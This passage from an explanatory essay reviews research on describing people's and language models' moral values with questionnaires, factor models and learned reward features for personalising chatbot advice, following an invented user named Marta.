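The models were more similar to one another than people were. In the scenarios, the correlation between any two models' profiles was at least 0.99, whereas between two people it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because some of the variation among people is noise. Each person answered only about 110 scenarios, and chose the same option only 69% of the time when a question was repeated. Nearly all the models answered thousands more questions, and averaging removed most of the noise in their profiles.

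Answering multiple-choice questions differs from giving real advice. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) had 25 models reply in their own words to 2,262 requests for advice. They took questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and turned each statement into situations with two possible actions, one in line with the statement and one against it. Ten people chose the better action in each situation, and another model judged which action each reply recommended.

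The models' ratings of the original statements predicted their advice poorly. For instance, they endorsed thinking before acting but often recommended the impulsive option. When nearly all the people agreed, larger models followed the consensus more often than smaller ones, but even some leading models went against it in 15% to 20% of cases.

When a question split people evenly, on average more than 90% of a single model's replies recommended the same action, and replies from ten different model families agreed at least 83% of the time. The researchers had told the models to choose one option, so ordinary replies may be more balanced. But a user who insists on a clear answer is unlikely to get a different one by switching chatbots.

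Human traits may be the wrong ones to measure in language models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested this with 300 questions about chatbot behavior, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. The answers of 25 models formed five highly reliable factors. Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' replies.

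The average correlation between a model's description of itself and the human ratings was 0.09. Only verbosity showed a moderate correlation, at 0.40. The correlation for guardedness, which raters judged most consistently, was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as much less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. With only 25 models, each of these correlations is imprecise, but the results suggest that human vocabulary alone does not explain the gap between self-descriptions and human ratings.

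Under some conditions, questions about a specific task predict a model's behavior better than Big Five personality scores do. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models what they intended to do in a task, such as a card game involving risk, and then gave them the task. When both happened in one conversation, the average correlation between intentions and behavior was 0.40 across tasks on risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), which is close to what psychologists find in people. Big Five scores predicted almost none of the models' behavior.

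When the questions and the task came in separate conversations, the link disappeared for sycophancy but remained for implicit bias and, to some extent, for honesty. Much of the original consistency probably came from the model having its earlier answers in its context. A chatbot advising Marta will not have answered a questionnaire first, so the results from separate conversations are more relevant to her.

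Kocielnik and colleagues also found that giving a model a character to play made its questionnaire answers more consistent across conversations but did not make its behaviour match those answers. A developer could therefore steer a chatbot toward Marta's profile, find a close match on the MFQ-2, and still have changed very little about the advice she gets.

Schwartz's values and the moral foundations are broad, like the Big Five. If only narrow questions predict behaviour, a developer would need a separate set of questions for each kind of request, and a short profile would be much less useful.

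### Scoring behaviour instead

A defender of target profiles can accept all this and stop giving the model a questionnaire. Yao and colleagues already scored replies directly when they built their Value FULCRA data. m then summarizes what the model does, and how the model describes itself is irrelevant.

The evidence for this approach is better. Huang and colleagues found that rewording the prompt changed their models' questionnaire scores by about 9% on average but the values in their scenario choices by only 2.5%. Scores from natural conversation can also keep the structure Schwartz predicts, at least in people. *Value Faces* (2026) scored values in people's conversations and found an average correlation of 0.26 between neighbouring values and −0.17 between opposite ones.

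But another language model usually does the scoring. This works well when the task is simple. Taubenfeld and colleagues checked 100 of their judge's decisions about which of two actions a reply recommended, and agreed with all of them. Broad traits are harder to score, and in Contreras's study the correlation between human and model ratings averaged 0.51. The model judges also relied heavily on length when they rated verbosity. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

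Using one model to check another can mislead developers. On responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings, so a developer who used only model judges would have concluded that the questionnaire worked.

A high score for a value may also reflect a model's writing style. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compared the morals that people and models drew from the same stories, using a language model to label the Schwartz values in the morals. The models' morals expressed more values overall. They overrepresented values that were already common in the human morals, such as security and benevolence, and underrepresented power, achievement and hedonism. The models' morals may just be more explicit about the common values, in which case a high benevolence score is weak evidence of what a model would prioritize when values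 conflict.

The models' behaviour also depends on the setting. In the study by Huang and colleagues, their choices about relationships and ethics formed one cluster, and their choices about work, money and education formed another. A single profile averages the two, so if Marta's chatbot is too cautious about careers and not cautious enough about family, its average security score could still match hers exactly.

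The most awkward problem is that Marta's profile v comes from a questionnaire, and people's questionnaire scores correlated at only 0.41 with their own choices. A model that copied those choices perfectly would also correlate at only 0.41 with the questionnaires, so a developer who compared the two would conclude that the model was badly aligned. Training it to close that gap would make it follow what people say they value over what they choose. Marta might want that, particularly if she regrets some of her choices, but the distance formula cannot show which she would prefer.

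The alternative is to score Marta's choices on the same scenarios as the model's. Huang and colleagues paid each participant $20 to complete a questionnaire and 120 scenario questions, which they expected to take two hours. Few users would spend that long setting up a chatbot. A developer could use fewer scenarios by covering only one kind of request, such as family decisions, but the profile would then apply only to those requests.

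## How much moral disagreement a few dimensions capture

Even perfectly measured scores miss any disagreement that falls outside the chosen dimensions. Two people who disagree about euthanasia may differ in how much purity matters to them, in a value the questionnaire leaves out, or in what they expect to happen to patients if the law changes. A moral foundations profile shows only the difference in purity.

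### Three factors or seven

Psychologists who analyse the same questions disagree about how many dimensions the answers contain. In *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire*, Harper and Rhodes (2021) gave 428 British voters the original questionnaire with nine extra questions about liberty. Parallel analysis, which compares the answers with simulated data, suggested five factors, but one had only three questions and another had two, both of which also belonged to a larger factor. They kept three factors: traditionalism, which combines the binding foundations; compassion, which combines care and fairness; and liberty. They acknowledge that this departs from the parallel analysis and explain that they wanted a short, coherent measure. The three scores still distinguished supporters of different parties and the two sides of the Brexit vote.

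Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, increased the number of foundations from five to seven. They developed their model on half of a British sample of about 2,000 people, checked it on the other half and tested it in four more samples. Care and fairness stayed intact. Loyalty split into loyalty to country and loyalty to clan, which covers family and community. Purity split into an aversion to disgusting or unnatural acts and a "sanctity" factor, with questions about God's approval, chastity and the different roles of men and women. The model also includes authority.

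Besides the foundations, their model includes factors for the questionnaire's two formats (relevance ratings and agreement with statements) and for broad tendencies that affect many answers. The table shows how the comparative fit index (CFI) improved as they added each part, in their largest sample (7,130 people).

| Model | CFI | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Five foundations | 0.813 | |
| Adding the two question formats | 0.877 | 0.064 |
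| Adding individualizing and binding factors | 0.913 | 0.036 |
| Adding two more foundations | 0.931 | 0.018 |
| Adding a left–right "tilt" | 0.955 | 0.024 |
| Adding a general tendency to give high ratings | 0.971 | 0.016 |

The two extra foundations account for about 11% of the total gain and the question formats for about 40%, although adding the parts in a different order would change these shares somewhat. *Measuring Morality* (Wormley, Scott and colleagues, 2023), which used answers from 464,229 people, also found that separating the formats greatly improved the fit. Much of the poor fit that critics hold against moral foundations theory therefore comes from the questionnaire's formats and is little evidence of how many moral concerns people have.

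The seven-foundation model estimates 232 quantities from 30 questions, compared with 100 for the standard model, and a more flexible model nearly always fits better. Still, it fitted the answers of people whose data were not used to build it, so it probably captures more than noise. The fit was weaker among 452 Chinese students, with a CFI of 0.932. Harper and Rhodes's three-factor model had a CFI of 0.87 in their own data, according to a 2024 correction by Zakharin and Bates.

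The extra detail might matter because Marta's loyalty score averages her patriotism with other kinds of loyalty. A chatbot advising her about her ailing father should take into account how loyal she is to her family, but her patriotism is irrelevant.

But splitting a scale makes each part less reliable. Harper and Rhodes found a reliability of 0.74 for the six loyalty questions. If half of the questions form a scale of their own and are no better or worse than the rest, its reliability is

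0.74 / (2 − 0.74) = 0.59.

The typical error grows from 0.51 to 0.64 standard deviations. The developer measures the right kind of loyalty, but less accurately unless Marta answers more questions.

### Seven kinds of cooperation, or only harm

Refitting the questionnaire can only rearrange the concerns it covers. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues started instead from the idea that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation, and derived seven: helping family, supporting one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting other people's property. Their list separates family from group, adds bravery and property, and drops purity, which they do not regard as moral.

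According to Zakharin and Bates, Curry and his colleagues rejected the moral foundations questionnaire because it fitted the answers of 1,042 British people poorly (a CFI of 0.910), even when they allowed for its two formats. That is weak evidence for their own cooperation list, since Zakharin and Bates later got the same questions to fit without it. The better argument for their list is that it gives important concerns their own dimensions. Duty to an ailing father, for example, has a dimension on Curry's list but falls somewhere between care and loyalty among the moral foundations.

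Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and other psychologists argue that all moral judgement is based on perceived harm. On their account, people judge an act wrong when they perceive an agent intentionally causing a victim to suffer, and they condemn apparently harmless acts because they see a victim where others don't. Someone who objects to the desecration of a Qur'an, for instance, may believe that harm will follow in this life or the next. In experiments by Gray and colleagues, people tended to quickly see victims even in supposedly harmless wrongs.

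In *Moral Foundations Theory*, Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013) say this forces everything into one category, and think "harm" has to be broadened until it means anything people consider bad. They cite experiments in which feelings of disgust unrelated to the act made moral judgements harsher, although other researchers have had trouble reproducing that effect. They also cite brain imaging in which stories about sexual deviance mainly activated areas associated with emotion, while stories about dishonesty activated areas associated with reasoning about other minds. This suggests that people process the two kinds of wrong differently, but they could still perceive harm in both.

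If Gray and Schein are right, a profile with only a harm score would be nearly useless, because almost everybody is against harm and the score would hardly vary. People would disagree about who the victims are and what hurts them, and neither the moral foundations questionnaires nor Schwartz's questionnaires measure that.

### What the scores predict

The best reason to keep a short list is that people's scores on it predict their opinions on concrete issues. In *Tracing the threads*, Koleva, Graham and colleagues (2012) asked 24,739 people about 20 issues, including abortion, same-sex marriage, torture and the treatment of the flag. Foundation scores predicted people's positions even after the researchers accounted for ideology, age, gender, religious attendance and interest in politics.

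Purity was the best predictor for most issues, which surprised the researchers. It predicted support for protecting the flag better than loyalty did. The scores also helped explain why one person can hold positions that seem inconsistent. Arguments about abortion, euthanasia and the death penalty all appeal to the sanctity of life. But purity best predicted opposition to abortion and euthanasia, while care best predicted opposition to the death penalty.

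Some of purity's predictive success probably comes from its questions about God and chastity, which are close to the issues they predict. Controlling for attendance at services does not remove every difference in religious belief. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, a review from Gray's laboratory, reports that researchers have used "purity" for acts as different as selling one's soul, having sex with a sibling and keeping an untidy home, and concludes that the concept lacks scientific validity. A score that mixes several things can still predict well, but a developer who steers a model toward it cannot be sure whether the model will become more religious, more easily disgusted or more concerned with tidiness.

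Researchers usually express predictive power as the share of variance explained, where 0% means the scores are no help and 100% means they predict every answer exactly. Miles and Vaisey (2015), in *Morality and politics*, tested 19 moral measures on a nationally representative sample of 1,508 Americans. These included the five moral foundations, Schwartz's ten values, and measures of moral absolutism and beliefs about parenting. Together, the measures explained about a third of the variation in political orientation, more than basic demographic and religious variables did. No single theory was sufficient, and the best predictors came from all four research traditions they compared.

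The foundations' contribution in that comparison is uncertain because the respondents had not taken the moral foundations questionnaire. Miles and Vaisey used another national survey to estimate statistically how the respondents would have answered it.

Explaining a third of the variance is respectable in social science but of limited help in guessing one person's position. The scores reduce the typical error to √(1 − 1/3), or about 82%, of its original size. If people's positions on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative have a standard deviation of 1.7, guessing the national average for everybody will typically be off by 1.7 points, compared with about 1.4 for guesses based on all 19 scores.

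Individual foundations vary widely in how strongly they correlate with political views. Graham and colleagues summarise data from volunteers on a research website. In the United States, the correlation between purity and conservatism was 0.58 (34% of the variance), and the average across 12 parts of the world was 0.49 (24%). For care, the American correlation was −0.35 (12%) and the average was −0.20 (4%). Zakharin and Bates cite a meta-analysis that found correlations close to zero in Black samples.

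These correlations also do not show that moral foundations cause political views. Harper and Rhodes cite research in which political orientation was more stable over time than foundation scores, which suggests that people partly adjust their stated morals to fit their politics. A profile would then record some of a user's party loyalty as if it were a moral value.

Differences between political camps also shrink when people judge specific acts. Researchers in Britain and the United States showed people pairs of short descriptions, each of a single violation, and asked which was worse. Strong liberals and strong conservatives weighed care, loyalty and authority differently, in the directions the theory predicts, but this explained very little of the variation in which acts people judged worse. The two camps ranked the acts in much the same order. They agreed far less when comparing statements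 from the moral foundations questionnaire in the same way. Graham and colleagues describe a similar result from a study in which liberals and conservatives rated 40 influential people of the twentieth century as moral examples. Conservatives did not give higher ratings to people known for loyalty or authority, although conservatives usually score high on both.

A target profile built from questionnaires may therefore exaggerate how differently two users want a chatbot to treat an actual case. It may also incorrectly predict which cases they consider moral issues. In five studies with 3,327 participants, *Values in Context* found that the link between a person's foundations and the strength of their moral conviction varied from issue to issue. Foundations seemed better at predicting which side people take than whether they see their position as a matter of right and wrong.

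### Values missing from the list

In 2007 Graham and colleagues offered $1,000 to anyone who could demonstrate a further moral foundation or show that two of their five should merge. Nobody won the full prize, but three entries received $500 each for proposing liberty, the avoidance of waste, and ownership. By 2013 the researchers were also considering honesty as a possible foundation.

The five moral foundations omit liberty, which makes libertarians look as if morality hardly matters to them. When psychologists grouped more than 20,000 Americans by their foundation scores, they found four clusters. Two were the expected secular liberals and social conservatives. A third, the religious left, scored fairly high on all five foundations, and a fourth, which contained the most libertarians, scored low on all five. But when researchers later asked nearly 12,000 self-described libertarians about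 economic and personal freedom, the libertarians scored higher than both liberals and conservatives. A chatbot with only the five scores would have wrongly treated libertarians as having few principles.

Schwartz's list does better here, since libertarians also scored highest on self-direction. But it has gaps too, and neither list includes a separate score for honesty. Suppose a friend asks Marta and her brother to confirm a false claim on a job application. The siblings might have the same loyalty score, but Marta refuses because she thinks lying is wrong, while her brother agrees to confirm the claim. Neither a moral foundations profile nor a Schwartz profile is likely to predict this difference.

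Leaving a value out can also distort the scores that remain. If language models score low on loyalty partly because they put honesty first, as Kirgis suspected, raising a model's loyalty score to a human average could make it more willing to lie for a friend.

### Same profile, opposite positions

Two people can hold the same values and still disagree about whom those values protect. Ruth, an invented neighbour of Marta's, gave exactly the same answers as Marta to all 36 questions of the MFQ-2. Both score 4.5 on care and 1.5 on purity. Suppose that each forms a view on abortion early in pregnancy by comparing the harm to a woman who has to continue the pregnancy with the harm to the foetus, and discounts the second according to the foetus's moral status:

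support for access = care × (harm to woman − status × harm to foetus).

Marta and Ruth both put the harm to the woman at 0.5 and the harm to the foetus at 1, but Marta gives the foetus a moral status of 0.1 and Ruth gives it 0.9.

- Marta: 4.5 × (0.5 − 0.1) = +1.8
- Ruth: 4.5 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −1.8

Marta supports access and Ruth opposes it just as strongly. Measuring care more accurately would not help, because higher care scores would move their totals further apart. If both scored 5 on care, their totals would be +2.0 and −2.0. A chatbot that relied on the correlation between purity and opposition to abortion would predict from their low purity scores that both women supported access.

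The same problem arises with animals, future generations and people in other countries. Schwartz's 19 values address it a little better than the moral foundations do, because they separate concern for other people from care for nature, but none of them covers the status of a foetus.

People may also agree on values and moral status but disagree about facts. Suppose Ruth and her sister both think a foetus has full moral status once it can feel pain. Ruth believes this happens at 12 weeks and her sister believes 24, so they disagree about an abortion at 18 weeks.

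A chatbot should handle the two disagreements differently. It can reasonably help Marta and Ruth each reason from her own view of moral status. It should give the sisters the same account of the evidence about foetal pain, even if one of them dislikes it. If a developer inferred value profiles from people's opinions on abortion, the sisters' factual disagreement would look like a difference in values, and the chatbot might then tailor its answers to preserve that disagreement.

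### Weights that change with the situation

A profile also gives each value a single score, though a value may matter more in some settings than in others. Marta, who scores 3.5 on authority, might give it a 5 in a hospital and a 2 at the family dinner table, so the average would be wrong in both places. The language models that Huang and colleagues tested also changed their priorities with the setting.

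*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that people develop new values when they take on a new role. Doctors learn to value informed consent and a good bedside manner, and parents learn values specific to parenting. The paper therefore calls for alignment targets that specify which values apply in which contexts. If developers tell a model only to be "good" or "wise", it argues, nobody can know which values the model will act on.

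People describe their own expectations of AI in a similar way. Participants in *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), which looks at the use of AI in research, often named scientific integrity and the reliability of results, and some mentioned intellectual humility or the originality of their contribution. They also named broader values such as sustainability and respect, but the values specific to research have no obvious place in a list of moral foundations.

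What a value is directed at matters as well as the setting. Harper and Rhodes describe an experiment in which liberals endorsed loyalty at high rates when asked about loyalty to a labour union instead of their country. Part of the gap between liberals and conservatives on loyalty therefore reflects which group the question names. The civic philosopher Peter Levine, in *Jonathan Haidt's six foundations of morality*, adds that a person may think about care in several ways in one complicated situation. Caring for an ailing father could mean moving home, paying for a nurse or respecting his wish to be left alone, and a high care score is consistent with all three.

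A developer could give each person a separate profile for each context. With six foundations and ten contexts, each person would have 60 scores. The MFQ-2 uses six questions per score, so at that rate Marta would have to answer 360.

### Longer lists of values

Some AI researchers have responded by making the list of values much longer, or by drawing up a new one for each situation. *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023) takes the second approach, using GPT-4 to name the values, rights and duties that bear on about 31,000 situations, which produced about 218,000 entries. Human annotators approved of 91% of the entries and could also report missing values. The researchers then trained a smaller model to list the values, rights and duties relevant to any new situation and to judge whether each one supports or opposes an action.

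For someone with an ailing father, such a model might list a duty to care for one's parents, a right to choose one's own life and the value of financial security. Such a list suits an Overton-pluralistic reply and solves part of the context problem, because a question about medicine or research would produce a different list. But the list doesn't show how much each consideration matters to Marta, and values that GPT-4 failed to name could be missing from the model's lists too.

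*Values in the Wild* (2025) built a taxonomy from the bottom up, identifying 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude expressed in hundreds of thousands of real conversations. These values depended heavily on the topic. Claude tended to express "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. A developer who scored the same conversations on ten basic values would have had trouble classifying either one. A long list is therefore useful for auditing a model, but it records the values the model expresses, not those its users would choose.

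*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that more detail can improve a model's behaviour. It uses a taxonomy of 60 values to compare the reasons that people and language models give for their judgements of the same dilemmas. People and models shared many of their most common values, so comparing only those values would have shown little difference. But the models drew on a much narrower range of values overall, and the gap was widest in ambiguous cases.

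The paper measures this range with normalised entropy. If pᵢ is the share of reasons that appeal to value i, and n is the number of values, the formula is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln n.

H is 0 if every reason appeals to the same value and 1 if the reasons are spread evenly over all n values. The models scored 0.46. With n = 60, a model would score this if it divided its reasons evenly among only six or seven values. Six broad scores could easily hide this narrowness, since a model can match people on care overall while giving the same one or two caring reasons every time.

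To widen the range, the researchers used Dynamic Moral Profiling, which samples a set of values from those that people express and has the model answer based on them. The method improved the match with human judgements by 64.3% on the paper's measure. It also increased entropy whether or not people agreed about the dilemma, but that alone would be little evidence of improvement, because a model that picked values at random would score close to 1.

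The target here was the spread of judgements in a population. Personalisation is harder, because each user would need a separate weight for every value. At six questions per value, a questionnaire would need 360 questions to cover 60 values and almost 20,000 to cover 3,307. Developers who want that much detail about one person have to infer it from a few choices or from a description in the person's own words.

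### When a coarse profile is enough

Graham and colleagues expected their list of moral foundations to change. They write that there may be 74 foundations, or 122, or only five, "but certainly more than one". They compare counting foundations to counting planets, since millions of objects orbit the sun but astronomers call only a few important ones planets. They defend the list on the grounds of its "pragmatic validity", meaning that it helps researchers answer existing questions and ask new ones.

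That defence is convincing when a developer wants to compare large groups or check which way a model leans. *A Unified Theory of Value Based Reasoning and Public Opinion* makes a similar case for two of Schwartz's four broad groups of values, self-transcendence and conservation. It finds that they shape Americans' opinions on economics, race, culture, civil liberties and foreign policy, and argues that public opinion research does not need an ever-growing list of values. Likewise, a developer does not need 60 dimensions to see that language models judge disloyalty more leniently than Americans do.

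A short list also works as a checklist for arguments. Graham and colleagues cite an experiment in which environmental messages won more support from conservatives when the messages appealed to purity as well as care. A chatbot asked to explain both sides of a dispute could check each foundation for arguments that many people find persuasive but that it had left out. An incomplete list does limited damage for this purpose, and a developer can add liberty or honesty once someone notices they are missing.

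Simulating people from a few scores is riskier. When researchers asked Americans to fill in the moral foundations questionnaire as a typical liberal or a typical conservative would, the answers had the right pattern, but the imagined gap between the two sides was larger than the real gap between even the most extreme partisans. Language models learn from text written by people with these stereotypes, so a model that has to infer the rest of a person's views from a few scores may well produce a caricature, as GPT-3 seemed to do with conservatives.

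A coarse profile can supply at most a first guess for personal advice. It might lead Marta's chatbot to mention her father's needs before her career, and a wrong guess there does little harm because she can correct it. The chatbot has to ask her what she thinks about abortion, or about what she owes her father in particular. The case for relying on a few scores gets weaker as users have less chance to correct the system. An automated system acting on Ruth's behalf might do something she considers gravely wrong because her purity score is low.

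Pragmatic validity also cannot justify the choice of values in a target. The psychologist John Jost objected that calling loyalty, authority and purity "moral" could lend respectability to jingoism, blind obedience and prejudice. Graham and colleagues answered that their theory describes people's moralities without endorsing them. Levine doubts that description and endorsement separate so cleanly, since any list of moral foundations implies a view about what counts as moral. Even if the theory only describes, a developer who turns its scores into instructions cannot use that defense. A developer who includes authority and leaves out honesty has made a moral choice and has to defend it with moral reasons, not with the questionnaire's success at predicting votes.

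## Dimensions learned from preferences and profiles written in words

Moral foundations theory and Schwartz's theory both start from a list of dimensions that psychologists chose. A developer can instead record many people's choices between pairs of replies and use a computer to find the dimensions on which the choices differ. A developer can also describe each person's values in ordinary language rather than with numbers.

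### Fitting features and weights

Film services have long worked in the first way. If people who enjoy one group of films also tend to enjoy another, a computer can infer hidden features that the films share and estimate how much each viewer likes them, without anyone defining "thriller". For chatbot replies, the formula is

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y).

Here r_u(x, y) is how much user u likes reply y to request x. A neural network produces φ(x, y), a short list of feature scores, the same for everyone, and w_u is that user's list of weights. The dot means multiplying each feature score by its weight and adding the results. The weighted rewards for Marta and Jonas used the same sum, but the developer had decided in advance that one of those rewards would stand for benevolence.

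Three groups proposed the method within weeks of one another: Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*; Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*; and Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. All three start from a record of which reply each person chose, and assume that user u picks y₁ over y₂ with probability

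σ(w_u · [φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)]), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. Training adjusts the network and each person's weights together to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

For a new user, the developer keeps φ fixed and estimates only the weights. Suppose training has produced two features and, as in LoRe, the weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Marta, a new user, chooses one reply from each of three pairs. Her first choice scores 2 points higher than the rejected reply on feature 1 and 1 point lower on feature 2. Her second scores 1 point higher on feature 1 and 2 points lower on feature 2. Her third scores 1 point lower on feature 1 and 2 points higher on feature 2. The table shows how probable her choices are under four sets of weights.

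| Weights on features 1 and 2 | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 40% | 20% | 80% | 6.4% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 62% | 38% | 62% | 14.6% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 40% | 19.3% |
| 1.0 and 0.0 | 88% | 73% | 27% | 17.3% |

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, the first pair differs in reward by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4, and σ(1.4) is 80%. These weights are almost exactly the best possible. But weights of 1 and 0 do nearly as well, so after three choices the developer knows that Marta leans toward feature 1 but not by how much. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for keeping only the best estimate and ignoring its uncertainty.

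### How many dimensions and how many choices

Bose and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 dimensions and kept the number that best predicted held-out choices. They compared LoRe with a single reward model for everybody and with two earlier methods of personalisation, VPL and PAL. VPL uses a neural network to turn a user's choices into a list of numbers. PAL learns a target profile for each user, in the form of an ideal point, and scores replies higher the closer they are to it. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted the choices of people who were not in the training data, where guessing would be right half the time.

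| Data | Choices from each new user | One model for all | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users with very diverse tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM (real conversations with chatbots) | About 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

The first row is the weakest evidence, because the researchers generated the simulated users with the same kind of weighted sum that LoRe assumes. On the Reddit summaries, LoRe gained only 2.4 points over the single model. The ten-point gain on PRISM is the most impressive, because the data come from real people in many countries and LoRe needed very few choices from each.

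Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six dimensions when they had 40 answers from each user. When they chose each new question to reduce uncertainty about the user's weights as much as possible, 15 questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. They also tested the system on 28 real volunteers, who each compared 15 pairs of replies so that it could estimate their weights. On 15 further requests, the volunteers preferred the personalised reply to GPT-4o's ordinary one 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. The dimensions came from simulated users, so they transferred to real people at least in part.

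Barreto and colleagues used simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. Given ten choices from a new user, their method predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten choices in a prompt, did no better than chance. When users' tastes varied most, the method needed about 32 learned features, even though the choices were based on only 13 properties. The number of things people care about therefore can't be reliably inferred from the number of learned dimensions.

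They also proved that their bound on the error shrinks to zero as the number of raters grows, but not when the number of raters is fixed, however many choices each rater makes. For a fixed budget, it is best to ask many people a few questions each.

It is harder to say which version of the method is best, because each group's method tends to do best in that group's own tests. PAL came last by a wide margin in the comparison by Shenfeld and colleagues. But in *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026), PAL was the strongest rival to the paper's own method on two datasets, and on another task it gained twice as much as LoRe.

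### Why learned axes have no fixed meaning

Suppose feature 1 happens to track warmth and feature 2 happens to track detail. Two replies to Marta's question about her father score (3, 1) and (1, 4). With her weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the rewards are 2.6 and 1.6.

Now replace the two features with their sum and their difference. The replies score (4, 2) and (5, −3). If Marta's weights change to 0.5 and 0.3, the rewards are

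0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.6 and 0.5 × 5 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.6,

exactly as before. The same is true of every other reply and, with a matching change of weights, of every other user. Yet the first axis no longer stands for warmth but for warmth and detail together. Since the two versions make identical predictions, no amount of data on people's choices could show which one is correct.

Shenfeld and colleagues state the general rule. For any invertible matrix R (one whose effect another matrix can undo),

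w · φ = (R⁻¹)ᵀw · Rφ,

so a developer can transform the features by R, make the opposite change to the weights and leave every prediction intact. They noticed the problem because their weights or features kept growing very large during training. A penalty on large weights cured that, but it leaves the axes free to rotate, because a rotation does not change the length of any list of weights. LoRe's rule that weights must be positive and add up to 1 removes more of the freedom, though not all of it.

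Distances between people also change when the axes change. If Jonas's weights are 0.2 and 0.8, he is 0.85 away from Marta on the original axes and 0.6 away on the new ones. Stretching one axis can change which of two users is closer to her. A developer must therefore give a reason for preferring one set of axes before putting learned weights into the distance formula for target profiles.

Factor analysis has the same weakness, and psychologists address it by deciding in advance which questions belong to which factor. Researchers usually interpret learned features after training. Shenfeld and colleagues showed GPT-4 the replies that scored highest and lowest on each axis and asked it for a label. Labels such as "Informal vs. Formal" resembled the traits the researchers had given their simulated users. Xu and colleagues found that the main direction in which their system shifted a language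 model was an interpretable value axis. For new survey respondents, the model's positions on that axis correlated at 0.73 with the respondents' own. Such labels are useful, but they apply to one trained system, and the next version may need new ones.

Many learned axes may also have little to do with values. People choose between replies partly on length and tone, and a method that predicts their choices need not separate these from moral concerns. It could learn that Marta likes short, informal replies without learning anything about what she thinks she owes her father.

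### Preferences that the data cannot reveal

If two replies have the same score on a feature, the difference in the formula is zero, so the user's weight on that feature has no effect on the predicted choice. If every pair in a dataset is like this, how much users care about the feature can't be learned from the dataset.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that this happens with ordinary preference data. Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the chatbot offers only secular replies to compare, the first group's preference never enters the data.

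To see how common the problem is, researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday requests and prepared contrasting replies, most of which differed on one of the two axes of Inglehart and Welzel's map: traditional against secular-rational values, or survival against self-expression values. In every country, participants' scores varied widely on both axes. The researchers also gave the requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner, which contained only 41% of participants' scores. The tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models shifted the other way in Hindi.

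The comparison exaggerates how varied people are. Each participant saw 20 requests, and only about 14 concerned these two axes, so a person's score on either axis rested on roughly seven choices and depended a good deal on chance, whereas the models' scores were averages over all the requests, repeated 20 times. But chance cannot explain why all the models landed in the same corner.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether training could recover the missing preferences. For requests from PRISM, they had GPT-4o choose whichever reply better fitted a given value, such as tradition, and then used these choices to steer two Llama models by four methods. The models hardly moved toward the value when the candidate replies came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models. LoRe's 71% on PRISM therefore probably reflects other differences between people.

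To remedy this, the researchers asked one model to write four replies together that "represent diverse values", instead of sampling four replies independently. Averaged across models, the share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented reply rose from 30% to 53%. Models fine-tuned on the new sets beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons, up from close to half. The experiment shows that the candidate replies matter. But because GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, it doesn't show how easily a model would learn from real people, who are less consistent.

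Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 requests. Shenfeld and colleagues had complained that most datasets lack this overlap and used language models to simulate the missing answers.

The study also shows that a preset taxonomy can reveal values missing from the candidate replies. A developer who relied only on learned dimensions would see only those on which the replies differed. Zhang and colleagues noticed the gap by comparing the replies with a map of human values. They acknowledge that two axes do not cover all human values, and a preference missing from both the map and the replies would still go unnoticed.

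### Describing a person's values in words

A written value profile is a short description of a person's values, used in place of a list of numbers. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), a language model called the encoder read some of a person's past ratings and described the values that might explain them. A second model, the decoder, learned to predict the person's other ratings from that description. Profiles for people who judged whether chatbot conversations were toxic included phrases such as "High tolerance for offensive language".

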